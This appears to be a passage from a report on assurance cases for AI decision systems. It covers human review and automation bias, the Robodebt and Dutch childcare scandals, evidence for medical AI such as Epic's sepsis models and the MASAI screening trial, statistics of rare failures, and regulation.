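The 60% has to come from a test, and it depends on which errors the testers chose. Suppose the reviewer spots 90% of easy errors, such as a wrong date of birth, and 30% of hard ones, such as an irregular income that looks like fraud. A test with equal numbers of each gives 60%. But the cases that confuse people often confuse models too. If 40 of the model's 50 errors are hard, the reviewer catches 9 of the 10 easy ones and 12 of the 40 hard ones. That leaves 29 errors, or 2.9%.

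Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If this one wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct decisions, the final error rate rises to nearly 4%. In general:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In the example, c has fallen to 42%, and the review does more harm than good once w exceeds about 2.2%.

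Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Radiologists in their experiment checked mammograms that a first reader, either a colleague or an AI, had marked. Over 1,760 readings, they corrected 20 of the 52 missed cancers and 193 of the 394 false alarms. They also made 68 new errors, including dismissing 13 cancers that the first reader had found. In total, errors fell by about a third, from 446 to 301. An assurance case that cited only the share of errors the second readers corrected, nearly half, would have overstated the benefit. The test set contained far more cancers than a real screening programme, so the proportions would differ in practice.

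### Over-reliance on AI advice

Reviewers can catch fewer problems when they see the AI's advice. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced NHS breast-screening readers read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same ones with it. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

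This affects any estimate of the combined miss rate that multiplies the AI's miss rate by the readers'. If an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers working alone would find 71% of those, 2.9% of cancers should get past both. If readers find only 39% of the cancers the AI misses, the figure rises to 6.1%. The study was small, and the AI had missed a cancer in nearly a quarter of the test cases, so the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

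Sossavi and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. Their second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when told who the first reader was. But most of the extra scrutiny was of the AI's false alarms, which Taib's readers also handled better with the AI than without it. The two studies are consistent if people are fairly good at rejecting a wrong mark but bad at noticing a missing one, as with omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The review claim should therefore cover false alarms and misses separately, with a catch rate for each.

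Completing a training course is poor evidence that a reviewer will resist bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no comparison group without access to AI and none without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

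Warnings about particular pieces of advice look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the rating models may find planted errors easier to spot than mistakes they would make themselves. Like any runtime monitor, the traffic light is least useful when it fails on the same cases as the model.

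Readers can over-rely on AI without making the overall result worse. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the false-positive rate was about the same in an interim analysis. A hospital could use this kind of evidence to argue that readers and AI together do better than readers alone. That may well be true even where the claim that readers catch the AI's mistakes is false.

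### Whether explanations help the reviewer

The largest recent experiment gives limited support to explanations, which developers often propose as the solution to over-reliance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

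| Format of the advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. In the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, though it still showed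 an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. The clearest warning comes from the ranked list, which resembles the way doctors are taught to think and led them to accept most of the model's mistakes.

An explanation is more likely to help if checking it takes less effort than doing the task again. Worledge and colleagues built a court assistant on this principle. It links each recommendation to a highlighted quotation or table in the case file. These files average 55 pages. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9% faster. The trial compared the assistant with no assistant, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the citations. Citations also do little to help a reader notice a document the AI overlooked, because they point only to what it found.

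Many older explanation tools compute an approximate explanation after the model has made its prediction, and Sánchez notes that different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The fact that a system explains its recommendations is therefore weak evidence for the claim about human review. A developer could instead measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice with and without the explanation.

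### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the job without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a camera) by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared those with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points.

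The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies had meanwhile risen from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find less. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

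In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, which is dangerous only if they still need the old skill. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

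A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval includes a modest decline in the odds of finding a growth, but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate.

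Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. But if a hospital's AI fails suddenly, its doctors will have been using it until then, as the Polish doctors were, and any such effect will not have had time to fade. If an assurance case names "staff revert to the old process" as the fallback, the hospital should support it with recent figures for unaided work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

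### Robodebt

The worst failures of the appeal claim have been in systems much simpler than these. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by under-reporting their income. The scheme used no machine learning, only a comparison of two sets of records and some division.

Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. If a recipient didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the income on the tax record evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claim benefits for the 13 fortnights of the second half, with no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 and receives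 a debt notice, although every report was true.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. An assurance case would have needed at least three claims that the evidence contradicted:

- *People learn of the problem in time to respond.* The early letters left out the telephone number of the team handling the reviews and didn't make clear how the calculation worked. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.
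- *The government has shown that each debt exists.* An average can't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. Officials had previously asked employers for pay records, but under Robodebt people had to find their own payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier.
- *An appeal corrects the mistake.* From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the loss of individual cases, did not challenge the rulings in a higher forum, and carried on averaging until 2019.

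Putting officials back in the process would not have been enough to fix Robodebt, because the fault was in the rule. An official who checked the division of annual income into fortnights would have found the arithmetic correct. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law, and an assurance case would have had to record that warning as a defeater. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

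### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay ruinous sums in childcare benefit. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. People often call it an algorithm scandal, which is partly right.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found that they were not told why an application had scored highly. The claim of human review therefore lacked one of its basic conditions, and officials could easily take a high score in itself as grounds for suspicion.

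Much of the damage had causes other than machine learning. The authority read the law strictly, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full contribution could lose the entire benefit. A family that received €10,000 and was €500 short might have to repay all €10,000. In the best-known group of cases, a fraud team investigating a childminding agency stopped payments to more than 200 families before establishing that any of them had done wrong.

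A claim of adequate notice would have failed because payments stopped before parents were given reasons, which came late or never. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A claim about the burden of proof would have failed because families had to prove their innocence without knowing what they were accused of. Parents could and did appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. The authority's success in court would have been misleading evidence of sound decisions, because judges were applying the same harsh rule as the officials.

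### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers both claims. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Like the fundamental rights assessment, these duties will now start in December 2027.

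An overseer has to consider more than accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that someone overseeing a hiring system has to protect candidates' fundamental rights and so can't simply adopt the maker's statistical definition of fairness. European discrimination law depends heavily on context, so there may be no agreed right answer against which to judge the overseer. In that case, nobody can calculate the share of errors the overseer catches, and an organisation would need other evidence, such as independent lawyers' reviews of a sample of decisions.

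The Act gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. This right depends on the same high-risk classification as the other duties, so it will probably have little effect before they start.

The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't count on avoiding the rule by having an official approve whatever the model suggests. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of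 how the system actually used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough, though showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

That test would have helped the Australian student. A reader can't check a letter that says "we found a discrepancy in your income", but can immediately see the mistake in one that says "we divided your annual pay by 26 and assumed you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight". An agency can measure the difference by giving volunteers both kinds of letter about decisions with known errors and counting how many volunteers find the errors.

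*Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) that is now under review, suggests giving people a summary of the assurance case as well. That could tell claimants how the agency tests for bias, but they would still need the reasons for the decision in their own case.

### Evidence that an appeal route works

People may not contest a decision even when it is wrong. According to Worledge and colleagues, only 6% of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond, although some of the judgments against the rest should never have been granted. A low number of appeals may mean that decisions are good, or that people don't know they can appeal, can't afford to or are afraid.

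Reversal rates are just as ambiguous on their own. Suppose an agency suspends 10,000 payments, 600 people appeal and 300 win. Half of the appeals succeed, but the share of all suspensions that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. To estimate that share, the agency has to check a random sample of the suspensions that weren't appealed. If independent reviewers check 400 of these 9,400 suspensions and find 40 wrong, about 940 people probably lost their payments wrongly and never appealed. Appeals would then have corrected 300 of roughly 1,240 errors, or about a quarter. The agency should also compare these figures between groups, since people who struggle with the language or have no fixed address may be the least likely to appeal.

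The speed of appeals has to be judged against how soon the harm occurs. If rent is due every month and a typical appeal takes ten weeks, a family can win its appeal after losing its home. An average can hide long delays, so the assurance case should report how long the slowest tenth of appeals take. The agency could also keep paying the family until it has decided the appeal, which would make delay much less dangerous.

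The agency needs to record why each appeal succeeded. If 300 appeals succeed for 300 different reasons, that suggests careless work. But if 200 of the 300 succeed because of the same rule, such as income averaging, the agency should suspend that rule and reopen every decision that used it, including decisions about people who never appealed.

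## What counts as enough evidence

An agency that checks 400 suspended payments can learn from them how often its decisions are wrong, but not whether families would be better off if it stopped using the model. Evidence can be plentiful for one claim and nearly useless for the broader claim that rests on it, so whoever writes an assurance case has to match each kind of evidence to the claim it supports.

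### What each kind of evidence can support

Suppose a hospital is considering software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The table lists the first five kinds of evidence in order of the claims they support, from the most modest to the most ambitious. Monitoring comes last because it can begin only once staff use the software.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it can support | What it leaves open |
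|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | The model can do the task on a standard set of cases | Whether this hospital's patients resemble those cases |
| Retrospective data | The model would have picked out past patients correctly | Whether it copes with live data, which arrive late and incomplete |
| Validation at new sites | Its accuracy carries over to other patients and equipment | How it performs at a site nobody has tested |
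| Silent running | It is accurate here, now, on live data | What staff will do with its warnings |
| Randomised trial | Using it changes what happens to patients | Rare failures, later versions and other settings |
| Monitoring in use | The earlier claims still hold | Whether the software caused any change in outcomes |

In silent running, the software processes live cases but staff don't see the output. This suits civil-rights uses well. A benefits agency could let a fraud model flag claims for three months without stopping any payments, so no family would lose money if the model turned out to be bad. During that time, investigators would check a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims.

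Silent running also keeps warnings from changing the outcomes they predict, as they do in live tests. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents sepsis, the records may show a false alarm. A false alarm can also be recorded as correct, because researchers often define sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), and the warning may prompt both orders.

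A randomised trial is the best evidence that a tool helps, because chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. But a trial of 1,000 patients will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, while incident reports from a million uses might reveal it. An assurance case with a strong trial showing benefit may therefore still need other evidence, such as incident reports, for its other claims.

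### The sepsis score that didn't carry over

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

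In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63, as Sánchez notes. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an exception. Results varied far more between hospitals than chance could explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure. A hospital therefore couldn't have predicted from this research how accurate the model would be on its own patients.

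Epic's figures may have been correct for its three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons why they didn't hold elsewhere. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so part of the model's score may have reflected that suspicion. Another is that comparisons used outcome labels that weren't based on clinical criteria. Scores don't always fall this much. Epic reported 0.73 for its model of unplanned readmissions, and the same meta-analysis found 0.70.

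Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new model beat the original at all four, and its AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own testing.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
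| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that did involve sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a flag was more likely to be right in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The choice of threshold matters even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. An assurance case for this model therefore needs local evidence for the threshold as well as the AUC.

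The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet and excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases. The excluded patients may have needed a warning least, since they were already very ill on arrival, but a hospital would still be wrong to claim that the model "catches 60% of sepsis".

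Wong and colleagues also checked whether the new model just repeats what doctors already know. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. That is good evidence that the model can detect sepsis before staff do, but the study had no comparison group without alerts, so it doesn't show that patients live longer.

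### What a large trial can settle

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, randomly assigned women to screening with AI support or to a comparison group that received standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to Lund University.

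AI support had raised the detection rate and cut radiologists' reading by 44%, but those results didn't show whether the single readings missed dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final analysis, which counted *interval cancers*. These are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

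| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, which they defined as no more than a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its target, but it did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers.

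It is also unclear whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those women would have harmed them without any benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but small tumours that haven't spread are also among the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that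 would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

A hospital outside Sweden would need further evidence. It may have different mammography machines and less experienced readers, and it will probably buy a newer version of the software than version 1.7, which MASAI used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for version 1.7, but the two did equally well on interval cancers, at about 45%. The trial supports the claim that this way of using the software works, and a comparison like this would support the claim that the version on sale is no worse at picking out cancers than the one in the trial.

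### The arithmetic of rare failures

The MASAI trial needed nearly 106,000 women to compare roughly 175 interval cancers. A group that made up a tenth of the participants would have had about 17, far too few to show whether AI support was safe for that group. Claims about rarer failures need even larger samples.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, engineers want to know how high p could still be. By convention they take the value that would have produced a clean test only 5% of the time:

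(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean cases needed | Total if the claim concerns a group that is 10% of users |
|---|---|---|
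| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

A hospital network that performs 20,000 emergency head scans a year needs 18 months to collect 30,000 cases. It would need 15 years to collect 30,000 cases from a patient subgroup that makes up 10% of its patients. The developer could recruit more patients from that subgroup, or ten such networks could pool their results and finish in 18 months.

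The last column assumes that nobody knows how the group's failure rate relates to everyone else's. Clean results from the majority can count for the minority too, but only with evidence that the tool, such as one that reads scans, works the same way for all patients. The risk scores that underestimated Black patients' needs show why this shouldn't be assumed.

Requiring a test with no failures can reject good systems. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 cases and a tool's true rate is a third of that, 1 in 30,000. The tool still has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 30,000-case test. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. They have to set the number of cases and allowed failures before testing starts, because a developer who responds to failures by extending the test until the figures look acceptable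 will eventually pass a system that should have failed.

The formula also depends on conditions that tests often fail to meet. The cases have to be independent, and 180 video frames of one stop sign are closer to one case than to 180. They also have to resemble the cases the system will meet in use. The system has to stay the same throughout, which it doesn't if the supplier updates it every month. Finally, reviewers have to notice every failure. If they spot only half, n cases with no recorded failures support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

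It is also easy to use the wrong denominator. The miss rate is a share of the patients who have a bleed, not of everyone scanned. To show that a tool misses fewer than 1 bleed in 100, the hospital needs to test it on 300 bleeds without a miss. If 5% of scans show a bleed, that takes 6,000 scans.

Testing alone can't provide enough evidence about the rarest failures. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Designers therefore rely on reasons to believe that the design is sound, and on backups that are unlikely to fail together. Developers of learned models have fewer such reasons, so they should either claim less or add safeguards, such as runtime monitors, that they can justify separately.

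### Trials first, or early access with monitoring

Supporters of trials can point to Epic's first model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted based on the developer's figures. Independent researchers took about three years to show how badly it could perform. A tool that seems helpful may do nothing or distract staff from sicker patients. It is also hard to remove once it is part of the routine. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

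The best argument against requiring trial evidence is that people suffer while researchers gather it. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. If its detection figures hold elsewhere, a country that screens a million women a year finds about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for each year it delays. Its radiologists, who are in short supply, also spend time on second readings that they could spend on other patients. By the time the trial ended, its software was out of date. Requiring a new trial for every version would keep patients on old versions indefinitely.

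Whether to release a tool before a trial can depend on how likely it is to be harmful and how quickly hospitals would withdraw it if it were. In an invented example, experts think a tool has a 70% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 100 extra deaths a year, and a two-year trial would show which. Over ten years, holding the trial first saves an average of 0.7 × 8 × 100 = 560 lives. Releasing the tool immediately saves an average of 0.7 × 10 × 100 = 700, minus 0.3 × 100 = 30 for each year that a harmful tool would stay in use. Early release is therefore better if hospitals would detect the harm and withdraw the tool within about 4.7 years. If the odds were even, they would have to do so within two years.

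Early access depends on monitoring that works and on someone with the power to act on what it finds. Detection is the harder part, because monitoring is much better at catching sudden, obvious failures than small changes in a common outcome. If a tool raised the death rate among 50,000 patients a year from 5.0% to 5.2%, 100 more of them would die each year, and no single hospital would notice.

The calculation also treats a death that the tool causes as equal to one it could have prevented. Many people think a hospital is more responsible for the first, especially if the patient never agreed to an experimental tool. The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) reports research by the Health Foundation, a British charity, which found that people put safety and strong evidence ahead of speed or economic opportunity. These views are a reason to tell patients about early use and let them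 decline, but they don't remove the harm from delay.

The two sides can often have most of what they want. If a health service can't install a tool everywhere at once, it can draw lots for the order in which hospitals get it. Patients start to benefit straight away, while the hospitals still waiting serve as a comparison group. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Sánchez describes one in acute stroke care at four centres. This design doesn't suit tools that could do serious harm quickly, which should go through silent running first.

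The argument that waiting does harm is weak for a fraud model. The agency can keep using its old checks in the meantime and may be able to recover overpayments later, but a family that loses its home can't get the lost months back. Since claimants bear the risk of a faster launch that benefits the taxpayer, it is hard to see why an agency should skip silent running.

### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually accepts weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and tests on past data are often enough. The FDA has expected more when no specialist checks the result. The makers of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease by itself had to meet targets set in advance, in a study of 900 people with diabetes. Sánchez reports that the software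 detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

The FDA also lets a maker submit a plan for future updates and then make the planned changes without a new application each time. In 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, but for other devices it generally wants test results and risk documents rather than a complete argument.

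In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which technologies are worth using. Its evidence standards for digital products require more evidence for software that diagnoses or treats than for software that handles administration. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* recommends these standards as a model for matching the evidence to the type of product. NICE can also support early use while the NHS gathers more evidence, as it did in 2023 for AI that outlines organs for radiotherapy, on condition that a professional checked every outline. In the same month, it called for more research before the NHS adopted AI to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Both technologies were promising, but a specialist is more likely to notice and correct a bad outline than a missed tumour.

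Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, may soon allow early access more widely. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026, and HTN's later report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

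The Commission's main idea is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. According to HTN, only healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI would take part in the first stage.

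The Commission also wants:

- monitoring throughout a device's life, with regular performance reports from manufacturers
- a way for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance
- a searchable public record of safety information, including incidents
- fines for manufacturers that break the law
- closer attention to products that makers themselves place in Class I, the lowest-risk category, some of which may need outside checks before anyone uses them
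- contracts that set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. However, it has promised only to explore staged authorisation, and it will publish a full timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA has committed to draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026 and to a consultation on classifying AI devices in 2027. It has also opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its supervised testing programme, to try out ways of monitoring devices after deployment, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

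The recommendations respond well to what went wrong with Epic's first model, since they would have required someone to monitor its performance from the start. They could still fail if regulators lack capacity or if the standard for ending supervision is too low. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, published by BMJ Group, casts doubt on whether regulators can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to widespread use. If a maker claims fewer than 1 serious failure in 10,000 uses, the supervised stage should last for at least 30,000 checked cases, however well the first few thousand go. An assurance case could state that number before the stage begins, along with the result that would end the trial early.

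### Developer data and independent tests

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know where a model is likely to fail, they can test every version before release, and they often hold more data than anyone else. An outside team may take years to publish its results, and the software may have changed by then. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model show that developers' results aren't always inflated.

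A buyer can't tell in advance which of a developer's internal figures are reliable. Epic's internal results for its two models looked about equally good, and only independent tests showed that one model held up and the other didn't. Developers also choose which tests to run and which to publish. For Epic's internal results on the model that didn't hold up, Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. A reviewer can't examine the data or method behind a figure like that, so it should carry little weight in an assurance case.

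An evaluation can be independent even if the developer takes part. The wildfire detector's developers tested it themselves before a separate organisation's images showed that it failed in cities. Independence matters most in choosing the cases, scoring the results and deciding whether to publish. MASAI was largely independent in these ways because cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for it, rather than the software's maker.

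One independent test can mislead. An honest team at MetroHealth could have published an AUC of 0.92 for Epic's second model, and a buyer at a hospital like Michigan's would have expected too much of it. Testing at four sites gave a better picture than testing at one, mainly because their results differed.

### Numbers and testimony

Statistics cover only the failures that somebody decided to count. A patient may report that an AI scribe recorded her abuser's account of an injury instead of her own, an error for which there may be no category. Testimony can also reveal failures sooner. Australians who received false Robodebt notices knew at once that they had reported their income correctly, years before the government stopped using income averaging.

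For other claims, the case against relying on individual accounts is just as strong. People who write in are not a random sample, and a moving story doesn't show how often the same thing happens. Suppliers can also collect moving stories to support their systems. A patient whose sepsis a model missed may not know that a model was used, and so may have nothing to report. Even if two groups of patients make the same number of complaints, one may suffer twice as many errors but report them half as often.

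Which kind of evidence should carry more weight depends on the form of the claim. One documented counterexample refutes a universal claim such as "no family loses its payments without notice", however good the average is. For a claim about a rate, such as "the scribe omits an allergy in fewer than 1% of notes", one omission proves little, and ten complaints are a reason to audit a random sample. The Commission wants the MHRA to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices. These reports are most useful as warnings, because nobody knows how many problems go unreported.

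Testimony can also help decide what to measure. In workshops for the Commission, 78 members of the public ranked accuracy as their top priority and said that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. Developers can learn from this that an average across all patients won't be enough, although the workshops can't establish how accurate a tool is.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a tool gets through 1,000 cases without a serious failure, and the highest acceptable rate of such failures is 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. This result isn't enough for a developer who has to prove that the tool is safe enough, but it also gives a regulator no evidence that the tool is too dangerous. The outcome therefore depends on which of them has the burden of proof. This matters most for small groups, where there will often be too little evidence to prove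 either claim.

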